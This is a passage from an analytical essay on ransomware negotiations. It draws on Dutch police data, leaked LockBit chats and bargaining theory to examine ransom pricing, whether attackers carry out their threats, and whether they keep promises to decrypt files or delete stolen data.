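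Companies with more revenue tended to pay larger ransoms across the 32 payments. A line fitted to the logarithms of payment and revenue has a slope of about 0.5, so a company with ten times the revenue tended to pay roughly three times the ransom. But revenue explains only about 39% of the variation, and predictions from revenue alone would typically be off by a factor of nearly three. Three companies with revenue of $7 million paid $66,917, $87,422 and $368,576. A company with revenue of $100 million paid $36,270, and one with $117 million paid $918,027.

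The sample also contains only victims who paid, and they were a small minority. An attacker who knew the most each victim would pay could have asked for slightly less and collected from every victim whose maximum justified the effort. A link between revenue and ransom would appear even if attackers knew nothing in advance, because richer victims can afford to concede more during the negotiation. Notes between attackers that gave a target price before the chat began would be much better evidence.

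Some of the chats look more like a search for the most the victim will pay. In one, the attackers wanted $13 million and the victim offered $300,000, then $350,000. The attackers replied that they would "never accept such ridiculous amount" and told the victim to multiply it by ten. They also rejected $425,000, then accepted $500,000, a 96% discount. In another chat, the price fell from $12 million to $1.5 million while the victim's offers rose from $1 million to $1.2 million, $1.35 million and $1.4 million. The shrinking increases suggested that the victim was near its limit, whether or not it was. A third company, asked for $2 million, made one polite request for a lower price, got $50,000 off and paid the rest. These attackers may have had a private target all along, but neither their opening demands nor their talk of a minimum would have revealed it.

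### Why victims pay high demands more often than low ones

The 2025 pricing study by Meurs and colleagues covers six decisions that span the whole negotiation. For each of the first five, they ran a separate regression on the 481 Dutch cases to estimate how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome when the other factors stay the same. The sixth, renewing demands after payment, happened too rarely for a regression.

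| Decision | More likely, or larger, with | Less likely, or smaller, with |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker is open to bargaining | Stolen data; backups of any kind, even ruined ones | |
| Victim answers | Higher revenue; an incident response firm | Fully recoverable backups |
| Attacker offers a discount | More days of talks; an incident response firm | Fully recoverable backups |
| Size of the discount in euros | Higher opening demand | Higher revenue; an attacker from a ransomware brand; stolen data; insurance |
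| Victim pays | Victim negotiated; attacker offered a discount | Fully recoverable backups; more days of talks |

The five regressions estimate 49 coefficients between them, so two or three would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The effect of insurance on the discount (p = 0.039) could easily be one of those, and the effect of recoverable backups on payment (p = 0.002) probably isn't. Meurs and colleagues also write that higher revenue made a discount more likely, but the p-value for that effect is 0.116. They expected well-prepared victims to get discounts more often, since such victims can hold out, but victims with working backups got them less often. Many of those victims probably had no reason to stay and bargain.

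The puzzle in the study's title is that victims seem more willing to pay when the price is higher. Attackers who set a low, fixed demand, especially below €10,000, seldom got paid, while those who opened high and then gave a discount got paid much more often.

Meurs and colleagues sort 87 cases by opening demand and size of discount. The victim paid in 62 of these cases (71%), compared with 57 of the other 394 (14%). This gap is mostly a selection effect. A victim who receives a discount has already answered the attacker, and the attacker has already judged the victim worth some effort. Most victims with good backups have dropped out by then. The two groups are so different that the gap is weak evidence of how any one victim would react to a higher price.

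Within the 87 cases, the paradox disappears, and victims paid less often when the opening demand was higher, as one would expect of any price. They paid in 82% of the cases that opened below €100,000, in 75% of those between €100,000 and €1 million, in 60% of those between €1 million and €10 million, and in three of the seven above that. Victims with larger discounts didn't pay more often. Of the 16 with a discount of up to 25%, 14 paid, compared with 10 of the 17 with a discount above 75%. Attackers probably gave the largest discounts when the victim was about to walk away. In the regression, too, the offer of a discount predicts payment, but its size doesn't.

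Besides selection, Meurs and colleagues suggest anchoring as an explanation. Victims compare the final price with the opening demand, so it feels like a bargain, an effect the economist Richard Thaler calls transaction utility. If anchoring made victims pay, high openings should raise the payment rate among comparable victims. The police cases provide weak evidence of the opposite (p = 0.068), and the transcripts provide strong evidence of it, since a tenfold higher opening cuts the odds of payment by almost three quarters (assuming base-ten logarithms, which the study uses elsewhere).

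Anchoring could still raise the amount that payers agree to. In the police cases, a tenfold higher demand went with a discount only about three times as large in euros, so attackers who asked for more received more. But attackers ask for more when they think the victim is rich, and rich victims would settle higher anyway. A cleaner test would look for attackers who overestimated a victim's revenue, for example by using the parent company's figure for a small subsidiary, and check whether those victims paid more than similar firms whose attackers had the right figure.

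A high opening demand could also work without changing the victim's perception. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) models a single counteroffer, which the attacker either accepts or answers by breaking off. The risk of an angry reaction depends on the offer as a fraction of the demand. An offer of $500,000 is half of a $1 million demand but only 4% of a $13 million one, so the same offer is riskier when the attacker opens higher. The attackers who accepted 4% show that a low offer doesn't always provoke an angry reaction.

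Once bargaining starts, the regression on discount size suggests that, other things equal, the discount in euros was roughly a third smaller when the attacker belonged to a known ransomware brand, and roughly a fifth smaller when the victim had insurance. The difference for brands fits the worry that other victims will hear about a discount, since a brand has more future victims who might expect the same. Insurance had no measurable effect on whether victims paid.

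### Comparing the groups

The 237 transcripts come from 23 groups, and four groups account for two thirds of them.

| Group | Transcripts | Median opening demand | Chats with a discount | Average discount across all chats | Victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akira | 61 | $390,000 | 44% | 22% | 33% |
| Conti | 32 | $1.04 million | 66% | 41% | 31% |
| REvil | 20 | $2.75 million | 50% | 35% | 35% |
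| LockBit 3.0 | 45 | $1.4 million | 31% | 8% | 7% |

REvil's typical demand was seven times Akira's, yet about a third of the victims in each group's transcripts paid. This is consistent with each group matching its demands to the kind of company it attacked. LockBit looks like the exception, and Meurs and colleagues suggest that its rigid pricing was a poor strategy.

LockBit does seem to have been rigid on price. When it gave a discount, the average cut was about 25%, compared with 51% for Akira, 62% for Conti and 70% for REvil. These figures divide each group's average discount across all chats by the share of chats with a discount, so victims who stopped writing before getting one don't lower them. How much this rigidity cost LockBit is much less certain, because its payment rate in these transcripts is far below the one in police disclosures.

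### Whether longer chats lead to payment

None of the shortest chats in the transcripts ended in payment, compared with 4.5% of those with 11 to 25 messages, 20% of those with 26 to 50 and almost half of the longer ones. In a regression that also includes the opening demand and the discount, a tenfold increase in messages is associated with about 50 times the odds of payment, on the same assumption about logarithms. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 to 500. Meurs and colleagues conclude that sustained engagement is the main driver of settlement.

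Their police cases seem to show the opposite, with victims less likely to pay the more days the talks lasted (p = 0.012). The two results don't strictly conflict, because a negotiation with 80 messages can take fewer days than one with 20. But Meurs and colleagues didn't measure messages and days in the same cases, so nobody can tell from their study which matters.

Paying itself produces messages, which is one reason to doubt the role of engagement. The victim has to get a wallet address, perhaps send a test payment, wait for confirmation, receive the key and ask for help if it doesn't work. Castaño and colleagues used software to sort the attackers' messages in LockBit's chats by topic. The ten most common topics include waiting for the technical team to supply the decryptor, carrying out the decryption deal and explaining the decryption commands, which mostly come up after the victim has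 decided to pay.

This alone could create the pattern. If payers and refusers both exchange 30 messages before deciding, and payers then exchange another 30 to complete the deal, every chat with more than 50 messages will end in payment even though the conversation persuaded nobody. The shortest chats contain no payments because ten messages are hardly enough to agree a price and deliver a key. A discount also takes at least a demand, a reply and a new price, which accounts for part of the link between length and discounts.

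Selection could add to it, because victims who mean to pay stay in the chat and those whose backups turn out to work leave. In the police data, long talks may mostly come from victims who are stalling. Hack and Wu note that a victim can stall while it rebuilds its systems. Such a victim adds days to the record and then doesn't pay.

Researchers could separate these explanations using existing transcripts. They could first count only the messages sent before the two sides agree on a price. If the link between message count and payment then mostly vanishes, the agreement was producing the extra messages. If the link survives, they could take all chats still open at, say, the twentieth message and record what each victim has written by then, such as whether it has asked how to pay. If later messages still predict payment among victims who had written similar things by that point, persuasion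 becomes more plausible. The best evidence would come from delays unrelated to the victim's intentions. LockBit warns victims in its standard message that replies sometimes take several hours because of time zones, and a gap in working hours might slow a chat without changing what the victim would pay.

### Delay as a signal

In the simplest bargaining theory there are no long chats at all. Two sides take turns making offers, each loses something with every round of delay, and both know everything about each other. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that they should agree immediately. If the attacker moves first, the price is

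(1 − v) / (1 − a × v) × the victim's reservation price

where a and v are the fractions of a deal's value that the attacker and the victim keep after one more round. If the victim loses 10% per round and the attacker 1%, the ransom is 92% of the victim's ceiling. If both lose 10%, it is 53%. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues draw the same conclusion for ransomware, that an attacker who can afford to wait gets close to the whole ceiling.

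Real talks take days or weeks, so some assumption must be wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to missing information. The attacker doesn't know how much the victim values its data, the victim doesn't know the least the attacker would accept, and the talks continue while the outage reduces the value of a deal. With full information, they advise the victim to settle quickly at the lowest price the attacker will accept. With private information, waiting can help the victim. A victim with more at stake loses more from the same delay, so a victim that waits gives the attacker a reason to believe that the most it would pay is low.

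This is hard to demonstrate, since victims with low ceilings also wait longer for other reasons. The best evidence comes from a much older ransom trade. Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018), in *Pirates of the Mediterranean*, studied captives whom Spanish teams bought back from the Barbary pirates of Algiers between 1575 and 1692. Notaries on 22 missions recorded what the teams paid for 4,680 people. The teams had instructions to hide their interest in the captives they wanted most and to delay, because owners would then often sell for less. (The captives bore the cost of the waiting.)

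In a plain comparison, each extra year in captivity went with a price only about 1% lower. But captives whom their owners overvalued would have waited longer and still cost more, which hides the effect of delay. Ambrus and colleagues therefore looked for delay that nobody had chosen. Families far from the ports and cities where the teams were based heard the news later, and their money took longer to arrive. The owners in Algiers presumably couldn't distinguish slow post from hard bargaining. When Ambrus and colleagues used only the delay caused by distance, they found that a year in captivity cut the price by about 8%. Ageing can't account for much of that drop, because a captive who was a year older at capture cost only about 1% less.

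The method fails if distant families were poorer or cared less. Ambrus and colleagues could check this for the captives whose families' contributions they had identified, and found no link between distance and the amount sent. They estimated that the Spanish side kept 54% of the value at stake, the pirates got 32%, and delay destroyed 14%. By their calculation, the pirates would have earned more with a single take-it-or-leave-it price, though many more sales would have failed. But the pirates evidently couldn't commit to one, since most captives went unsold on the first trip and sold for less later.

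The plain comparison was far off in the Algerian case, and the regressions of Meurs and colleagues are plain comparisons of the same kind, so the true effect of delay on ransomware prices could be much larger than they suggest, or smaller. The size of the Algerian effect doesn't transfer to ransomware, though. A captive's value to the rescuers fell by only about 2% a year in captivity, so most of the price cut came from what the owners inferred. Locked files lose value by the day, so a lower price after two weeks may just reflect a smaller loss left to prevent. An attacker can also accept a much lower price because locked files are worth nothing to him, whereas an owner could put a captive to work or sell him to someone else.

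In *Barrgh-gaining with Somali Pirates*, de Groot, Rablen and Shortland (2012) analysed 179 hijackings and found that ransoms were relatively low after short talks, highest after talks of middling length and low again after very long ones. A study of ransom chats that fits only a straight line between the length of talks and the ransom could miss a similar pattern. Ransoms also followed what owners had previously paid for the same type of ship, and naval patrols pushed them up. According to Nautilus, patrols made successful hijackings rarer and more expensive, and the pirates kept their total income about level by bargaining harder over the ships they did take.

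Victims may have to guess whether the attacker copied anything. In the signalling model, the attacker can send evidence, such as a list of the stolen files, and forging that evidence costs more than producing it honestly. Suppose the dollar values are the same as before and attackers succeed in copying data nine times out of ten. If genuine evidence costs less than $100,000 to produce and a forgery costs more than that, only attackers with real data will send evidence, so victims can believe it. If a forgery costs less than $90,000, there is a stable outcome in which every attacker sends evidence and victims learn nothing from it. Better monitoring helps victims because it makes convincing forgeries harder to produce.

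The size of a ransom payment may depend heavily on whether the attackers stole data. Meurs and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 429 Dutch attacks, in which victims whose data was stolen paid about as often as other victims, but their payments were 5.5 times as large. The theft itself probably explains only part of that difference, because attackers may take more trouble to copy data from richer victims.

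## Checking whether threats are carried out

Victims pay much more when they believe somebody has their data, so attackers gain by claiming a theft whether or not it happened. To judge such a claim, a victim needs an estimate of hN, the chance of harm after a refusal. For stolen data, it has two parts:

hN = t × p

Here t is the chance that the attacker has the data, and p is the chance that an attacker who has it publishes it after a refusal. With t = 0.6 and p = 0.5, hN is 0.3. A victim with good network logs can often find out whether the attacker has the data, but it can learn about p only from what happened to earlier victims who refused.

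### What it costs to carry out a threat

With encryption, the attacker carries out the threat by doing nothing, so hN is close to 1 for a victim who can't repair the damage another way. The harm can continue after the attacker no longer wants it. LockBit gave two Russian public bodies free decryptors that didn't work, according to Forescout, a security company that read the leaked chats.

Publishing copied files takes an attacker almost as little effort as withholding a decryption key, and it may earn money. Some posts on LockBit's leak site listed prices for downloading the data, destroying it or extending the deadline by 24 hours. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025) infer from the wording of these posts that LockBit had often released only part of the data. That would make sense, since buyers have little reason to pay for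 data that anyone can download. An attacker also gains nothing by backing down, so either threat is believable without much commitment.

Attacking again, phoning staff or writing to customers takes work for each victim, and after a final refusal that work brings in no ransom. Ellsberg described this problem, so one would expect many of these threats to be empty. These actions are more useful while the victim might still pay. According to Forescout, one LockBit affiliate flooded employees' inboxes and phoned them repeatedly. Coveware (2026) warns that attackers may approach a victim's clients first, with a sample of the stolen data, so that the clients push the victim to pay. Harm during the talks is therefore weak evidence of what attackers do after a refusal.

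Repeat attacks seem to be rare. Of the 481 Dutch victims, 17 had another ransomware incident. Only two of the 362 who hadn't paid were hit again within days, and both had restored their backups without cleaning their systems first, so the attacker may not have needed to plan a second attack. Meurs and colleagues found no clear link between the two incidents in cases where the second came later.

There is less evidence on threats to contact customers. Binary Defense, a security vendor, reports a survey by another vendor, Venafi, in which 38% of attacks included a threat to extort the victim's customers, and 8% of victims refused to pay and attackers then tried to do so. If both figures are shares of all victims, attackers carried out about one threat in five. But some threatened victims must have paid, and if half did, attackers carried out about 42% of the threats against those who refused.

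### Matching refusals to leak sites

To estimate how often refusal leads to publication, a researcher needs a list of refusals that doesn't come from the leak sites themselves. Police files, a response firm's cases or a hacked database would do. The work then goes roughly like this:

1. List the victims who refused, with the attacking group and the date of the refusal.
2. Search leak-site archives for each name, under every brand.
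3. Give each case the same time to appear, say six months, and drop refusals that are too recent.
4. Record whether the site showed only a name, a sample or the full data.

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) links Dutch police reports, incident response firms' cases and leak-site lists to estimate how many attacks go unreported. Calculating how often attackers carry out their threats requires records linked in the same way.

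The second step is hard because groups misspell victims' names or add phrases to them. Müller and Yannikos (2026), in *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data*, combined lists of about 25,700 posts each from two tracking services. Their software scored each pair of names by doubling the number of matching characters and dividing by the total length of both names. They accepted perfect scores automatically and checked by hand every pair that scored between 0.8 and 1. The merged list had 28,127 entries, so each service lacked roughly 2,400 entries that the other had. They removed 498 entries that were only announcements, and found 791 posts that a name search can't match because they hid the victim's name.

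These errors can be corrected. Let m be the share of published victims that the search finds, and f the share of unpublished victims that it wrongly matches. Then

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (m − f)

If a search finds 85% of the victims whose data was published, wrongly matches 2% of the others and gives a publication rate of 40%, the true rate is about 46%. Researchers can estimate the share of published cases the search finds by testing it on victims whose data they already know to be public.

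The LockBit leak allows a rough estimate of how often threats were carried out. LockBit's site named 12 of the victims who negotiated. If none of those 12 had paid, LockBit had named 14% of the 85 negotiating victims who hadn't paid. The counts by Gray and colleagues give at most 21% (29 of 138 companies).

Both figures are probably too low. Some of those victims were still negotiating when the leaked chats end, about a week before the hack. Almost three weeks after the hack, the Australian magazine Information Age reported that LockBit had named no new victims since. LockBit therefore had only about a week to carry out its threat against anyone who refused in the last days of the chats. The same problem affects Forescout's finding that, in five of the 20 cases it reviewed, the victim went silent without paying and no data appeared. Forescout suggests that affiliates lose interest in victims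 who are worth little or don't respond. At least one of the five affiliates went on attacking others, so he hadn't retired.

Public transcripts have the opposite bias. Pa Pa and colleagues note that LockBit often put chats from failed negotiations on the victim's page. In a collection built from those pages, LockBit appears to have exposed every victim who refused. The estimate for a single brand could therefore range from 14% to 100%, depending on how the refusals were collected.

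Case files can overstate p, the probability that attackers publish stolen data when a victim refuses to pay. In their 2023 work on deception, Meurs and colleagues counted data as stolen if log files showed it leaving or if it later appeared on a leak site. This is a sensible way to find thefts, but it counts every published theft and misses unpublished ones that the logs don't reveal. Suppose attackers steal data from 100 victims who refuse, and publish it for 40. If logs reveal half of the other 60 thefts, the files will contain 70 thefts and 40 publications, so p will appear to be 57% instead of 40%.

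### How listing and delisting mislead

A leak site can name a victim without publishing its data. Pa Pa and colleagues checked LockBit's site every six hours for 532 days, from June 2023 to December 2024, and followed 1,856 victims. A victim might first appear with a countdown, then with its data published, and later disappear. Some came back a week or more after LockBit removed them.

LockBit removed 8.5% of the victims with a countdown from its site before publishing any of their data. Pa Pa and colleagues think this suggests private settlements, but they also say that removal can be routine cleanup. If so, 8.5% is closer to an upper limit on the share of victims who settled at this stage than a measurement of it. LockBit also removed some victims after publishing their data, and a researcher who checked the site only at the end would mistake these for threats that LockBit never carried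 out.

Publication isn't always a response to a refusal to pay. *Don't pay ransom on the promise your data will be deleted* (2020), a DataBreaches.net article, reports Coveware's warning that data may be published, by mistake or on purpose, whether or not the victim pays. A leak that would have happened anyway shouldn't count as punishment for refusing. The risk of such leaks also makes a promise of silence less valuable, because the data may come out even after payment.

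### False claims of theft

In their 2023 paper, Meurs and colleagues examined 452 attacks that had encrypted an organisation's files, 354 from Dutch police records and 98 from the response firm's. In 50.4% of them, nobody could establish whether the attacker had taken data, even with hindsight. Some attackers falsely claimed a theft and others stole data without mentioning it, but Meurs and colleagues don't say how many did each, so readers can't calculate a bluffing rate.

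Meurs and colleagues describe six cases in which the attacker claimed in the ransom note to have stolen data. In four, the attacker offered no proof and the victim doubted the claim. None of these victims' data appeared on a leak site, which Meurs and colleagues take as a sign that the victims were probably right. But two of the four had paid because their backups were inadequate, so only the other two had tested the threat. In the fifth case, the attacker sent a list of stolen archives, and the victim paid to protect its customers' data even though it had backups. In the sixth, the victim studied the list of files, decided they weren't important and refused to pay, and the group published them.

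Three refusals are far too few to estimate a rate. Police officers also told the researchers that some groups publish only the data of large organisations, to be seen as attacking prominent victims. A small firm's data may therefore have been stolen even if it is never published.

In the signalling model, attackers who have stolen no data fake evidence of theft whenever faking it costs little enough. Meurs and colleagues worked out the consequences using values close to those in real attacks. Recovering without the key costs the victim 20 units, a leak costs 10, and paying adds 10 in legal and other costs to the ransom. The attacker succeeds in stealing data 60% of the time.

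- A victim who is sure of the theft will pay up to 20 + 10 − 10 = 20.
- A victim who is sure there was no theft will pay up to 20 − 10 = 10.
- A victim who can't tell will pay up to 20 + 0.6 × 10 − 10 = 16.

With these values, faking is profitable if it costs less than 6, and every victim then faces a demand of about 16. Meurs and colleagues consider this the most likely outcome in practice. Honest signals would produce the same average, since 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 is also 16, so bluffing doesn't raise the average ransom in the model. It raises the ransom for victims whose data is safe and lowers it for victims whose data was stolen, which benefits attackers who stole nothing at the expense of those who did. This result depends on victims knowing that 60% of attackers have stolen data and discounting claims accordingly. A victim who believed every claim would pay 20.

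Meurs and colleagues arrived at 60% by judgement, lowering an industry estimate of 80% to allow for worthless data. Sophos's 2026 survey suggests a lower figure, since attackers both encrypted and stole data in 16% of attacks, or about 29% of those with encryption. At 29%, the uncertain victim would pay up to about 13. But managers may not know about every theft, so 29% could be too low.

### Samples as proof of possession

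A victim can ask for evidence of the theft, but a few files prove only that the attacker has those files. A list of file names proves even less, because an attacker inside the network can copy the list without taking the files. In their companion model, Meurs and colleagues add that evidence helps the victim estimate the value of the stolen data, which the attacker usually can't judge. The sixth case shows how this can backfire on the attacker.

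One LockBit affiliate told a victim that the group's rules forbade showing the full file list before payment, but an attacker with no files would say the same.

Test decryption doesn't have this drawback, since the victim already knows what its locked files are worth. Information Age found test decryption in 11 of the 12 LockBit chats it read, and in some the attacker offered it before the victim asked.

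### Deadlines and borrowed victims

Attackers often threaten to double the price after 48 hours. Meurs and colleagues, in the pricing study, cite earlier work in which experienced negotiators said that attackers rarely do so. This is probably because the most a victim would pay falls with each day of the outage, so the attacker would be demanding $1 million from someone who had refused $500,000 and would now pay even less. An attacker might still double the price to make later victims take the threat seriously.

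Deadlines still work on some victims. The Swiss cloud provider that paid $2 million in the LockBit leak agreed to pay in full after the affiliate threatened to double the price if payment was late. Nobody can know whether the affiliate would have carried out the threat. Attackers do sometimes impose small penalties. In one chat that Information Age read, the attacker withdrew a 10% discount when the victim kept haggling. A fair test would count only victims who let a deadline pass, and compare the prices they were offered before and after it.

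Coveware says that attackers exaggerate how much they took and also impersonate other groups. But a group that claims another group's victim may really have the data. Castaño and colleagues describe a RansomHub victim who was puzzled to find itself dealing with LockBit. The affiliate had switched from RansomHub to LockBit and brought the data along. If LockBit had published that data, anyone checking only RansomHub's site would have wrongly recorded the threat as empty.

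In a newer scheme, a group calling itself Ransom Busters offers earlier victims a break-in to the attackers' servers to delete the stolen files, for $20,000 to $60,000, according to ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Scam Group Claims It Can Help Delete Stolen Data* (2026). Researchers think the group is probably the original attackers or their associates.

### What the wording shows

Victims could learn something from the chat if real threats were worded differently from empty ones. In *Preliminary Insights in the Language of Extortion in Ransomware Dialogues*, Cerutti, Giacomin and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to give each message in the Ransomchats collection two labels, then checked the labels by hand. The first label describes the act the message performs, such as informing, instructing or committing to do something. The second describes its role in the argument, such as adding pressure,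 reasoning in "if you don't, we will" form, appealing to fairness or making the speaker look trustworthy.

They then divided each chat into 20 equal parts. The first three parts mostly contain messages that keep the conversation going or build credibility, with moderate pressure. From the fourth part to the twelfth, appeals to fairness are the most common type of message, and conditional threats and promises become more frequent. After that, factual messages are the most common, and many of them are confirmations and technical instructions.

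These charts combine both sides' messages, so some of the appeals to fairness are victims pleading for a lower price. The charts also group threats to publish with promises to send the key, because both commit the speaker to a future action. Cerutti and colleagues do not report how often the human checkers agreed with the model. They warn against reading much into the groups that seem to use almost nothing but pressure, since the collection has few of their chats.

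Castaño and colleagues sorted the attackers' messages in 51 LockBit chats by topic, using software that converts each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups similar messages. They tried between 2 and 100 groups, settled on 24, and had a language model name them. Only one of the ten largest groups consists of threats, which are about losing or sharing data. The groups overlap heavily, with a separation score of 0.124 on a scale where 0 means overlapping and 1 means clearly distinct.

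One reconstruction of LockBit's playbook links each topic to the one that usually came next and treats any gap of more than three hours as the start of a new conversation. LockBit can take that long to reply, so this rule will sometimes separate a threat from what followed it. The recurring sequences still support the idea that affiliates follow a routine.

When affiliates follow a routine, the wording of a threat is a poor guide to intent, because they can send the same threat whether or not they have the data. One of the six ransom notes threatened to sell the victim's data to fraudsters, report the company to regulators and offer the files to its competitors. The attacker supplied no proof of the theft and never mentioned stolen data again during the talks.

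Neither study checked which threats the attackers carried out. Before looking at any leak site, a researcher could mark the threats that contain details only someone with the data would know, such as the contents of a named contract. They could then compare how often the same group published the data of victims who refused to pay after detailed threats and after generic ones. The LockBit leak probably has too few named victims for this comparison.

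## Checking whether promises are kept and whether reputation enforces them

A victim who believes the threat still has to judge whether paying will help. That depends on hP, the chance of harm despite payment. In double extortion, the victim needs one estimate of hP for the locked files and another for the stolen data. Researchers have a reasonable estimate for the files, but for the data they have a few cases, most of which came to light through police raids or quarrels among criminals.

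### What happened to 119 victims who paid

Meurs and colleagues checked the files of the 119 Dutch victims who paid for problems after the payment. Three victims (2.5%) never received a key. Another eight (6.7%) received one that came late, opened only some files or didn't work at first. At least nine (7.6%) faced a further demand. Some of these nine may also be among the first eleven, so between 11 and 20 of the 119 (9% to 17%) had a problem.

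The three victims without a key lost contact with the attacker as soon as they paid. One service company paid €300,000 after two hours of talks, waited two more days for a key that worked and was down for nine days in total. Attackers who demanded more money typically claimed that the first payment had covered only some of the servers. One company paid €10,000 and then learned that the attacker wanted €10,000 per server, about €1.3 million altogether. It refused, and recovery cost it €2.5 million to €3.5 million. Another paid €6,000, then €4,500 more, and got everything back.

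These failures lower the ceiling only modestly. Suppose a victim would lose $1,000,000 without its files and has no other way to recover them, so hN = 1. If only the three missing keys count as harm, hP is 0.025 and the victim should pay up to $975,000. If all 20 problems count as total losses, which greatly overstates the harm, hP is 0.17 and the ceiling is still about $830,000.

Meurs and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because reporting after an incident is incomplete. A victim who goes to the police in the first days may never report that the key later failed on half the servers, and the case then looks like a success. If the files recorded the aftermath for only 60 of the 119 payers, the 11 key problems would be 18% of the known outcomes.

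These figures are lower bounds for the 119 victims, but perhaps not for everyone who pays. Victims whom the attacker cheated have more reason to talk to the police than victims whose key worked, which would push the police figures up.

*Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) cites an older and much bleaker result, a 2018 industry survey in which victims who paid recovered their data only about half the time. The paper points out that such a figure doesn't show whether half the criminals always return the files or every criminal returns them half the time. The Dutch results have the same weakness, because one gang could be responsible for all three missing keys and the published case studies don't name the groups.

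### Why a victim can test a key but not a deletion

A victim can test a decryption key within days but has no way to check whether stolen data was deleted. Coveware by Veeam points out that someone who pays for deletion may receive only a promise in a chat message. Even convincing proof of deletion shows only that one copy is gone, and the operator, the affiliate and whoever sold them access could each hold another.

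It helps to split the estimate. For data that the attacker really has,

hP = k × u

Here k is the chance that somebody keeps a copy after payment, and u is the chance that whoever keeps it uses it against the victim. Suppose L = $1,000,000 and the attacker publishes half the time when victims refuse. An attacker who always deletes the data can ask for up to $500,000. One who never deletes it, but uses his copy only one time in ten, can still ask for up to $400,000. If he uses it four times in ten, he can ask for up to $100,000. An attacker who lies about deleting the data can therefore still sell his silence, even though he could break it later.

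The value of u grows over time. If a retained copy has a 3% chance of becoming public each year, it has a 26% chance of becoming public within ten years. A researcher who follows payers for six months would miss nearly all of that risk.

None of the further demands in the Dutch files followed a failure to delete stolen data, which is somewhat reassuring. But Meurs and colleagues don't report how many of the 119 had paid to have stolen data deleted. If, for illustration, 40 had, finding no such demand would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The files also end on 1 January 2023, so they would miss any later demand from a criminal who kept a copy.

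### Copies that outlived the payment

In February 2024, police from several countries took over LockBit's servers in Operation Cronos. The Record reported that, according to British police, some of the data on the servers belonged to victims who had paid. In May, Britain's National Crime Agency went further, writing in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* that LockBit "did not routinely delete" stolen data after a payment. In October, the agency published its analysis of a LockBit administration panel. According to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*, the panel contained no record of anyone deleting a victim's data since 2022.

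American prosecutors allege that the operator, Dmitry Khoroshev, kept the copies himself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware* estimates that LockBit took in at least $500 million, though much of that will have been paid for decryption keys. Even the affiliates didn't know about the copies, according to the headline of a DataBreaches.net article, *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them?* (2024). If so, an affiliate could have promised deletion in good faith, deleted his own copy and still misled the victim.

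The police had a motive to publish the worst they found, since Sophos describes damaging Khoroshev's reputation as a key goal of the operation. But they also had the servers, and if deletion records are missing for every payer, that is hard to explain innocently. So k was probably close to 1 for LockBit.

Nobody has published u. The agency could probably estimate it, because it holds the chats, the payment addresses and the record of which affiliate attacked which victim. It could list the victims who paid and search for their data on every leak site since. It could start with the site LockBit set up after the takedown. The agency says LockBit padded that site with victims from before February 2024, but it doesn't say whether any of them had paid.

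The Change Healthcare attack, also in February 2024, tested both kinds of promise with one payment. BlackCat allegedly gave the company a decryption key and nothing else, according to another DataBreaches.net article, *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers* (2024). The affiliate whom BlackCat had cheated still had the data. A month later a newer group, RansomHub, listed Change on its leak site and threatened to publish four terabytes of data unless somebody paid again. SecurityWeek reported that former BlackCat affiliates had been joining RansomHub, which would explain how it got the files. RansomHub leaked at least some of them, according to IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment*.

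BlackCat could send a decryption key because its own software had locked the files, but the affiliate who held the copies had just lost his reason to cooperate.

In the third case, the attackers may even have intended to keep their promise. Klue, a firm that collects market intelligence for other companies, detected a breach on 12 June 2026. The attackers had accessed its customers' sales records, and a little-known group called Icarus claimed the theft. According to SpyCloud's *Cybercrime update 17*, Klue had told customers by 24 June that Icarus had agreed to delete the data. Klue said it had indications that Icarus was doing so.

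Then a second group posted a list of 195 supposed victims and demanded money from them. Icarus said this group had exploited a mistake by the Icarus operator and held only samples, according to The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it*. SpyCloud describes the second group as affiliated with Icarus, which makes that explanation less convincing. Icarus asked Klue to tell its customers not to pay the second group. Klue suggested that customers ask the group for a random sample as proof.

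The only known source for the claim that Klue paid is the second group, and TechCrunch couldn't verify it, so the case can't count as a broken contract. It still shows that k depends on more than the attacker's honesty, because a careless thief who intends to delete the data can lose it first. It also shows that the buyer of a promise may not be the one it is meant to protect, since the second group went after Klue's customers.

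Some victims still pay for such promises. *US government body paid $1M in data-theft extortion* (Popa, 2026) describes an American public body, possibly in Ohio, that paid the group Kairos $1 million to suppress stolen files. Kairos hadn't encrypted anything. The evidence is a leaked chat and a bitcoin trail, so the payment didn't keep the negotiation secret.

### When keeping a promise pays

An extorter with no conscience will still keep a promise if breaking it would cost him more in later business than it brings in now. Let G be the one-off gain from cheating, and D the revenue he loses in every later period because victims trust him less. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he puts on the next period compared with this one. The stream of later losses is worth δD + δ²D + δ³D and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ) × D. Honesty pays if

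G < δ/(1 − δ) × D

Suppose cheating brings in $100,000 now and costs $20,000 a period afterwards. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the later losses are worth 9 × $20,000 = $180,000, so the extorter keeps the promise. At δ = 0.8, they are worth 4 × $20,000 = $80,000, so the extorter cheats. The gain and the later losses are equal at δ = 5/6, or about 0.83.

δ depends on how likely the extorter thinks he is to be shut down, as well as on his patience. If he would otherwise weigh the next period at 0.95 but sees a 15% chance that police shut him down before then, his δ is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, and he cheats. With a 5% chance, he stays honest. Police pressure can therefore make the remaining gangs less reliable, which hurts the victims who pay them and lowers what later victims are willing to pay.

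Cartwright and Cartwright work this out in a model of encryption extortion. In each period the criminal attacks a new victim and names one price without knowing how much the victim values the files. The victim pays if the price is below that value times the victim's estimate of the chance of getting the files back. The criminal then decides whether to return them. The cost of returning them, mostly the time it takes to help the victim decrypt them, is G, the amount he saves by cheating.

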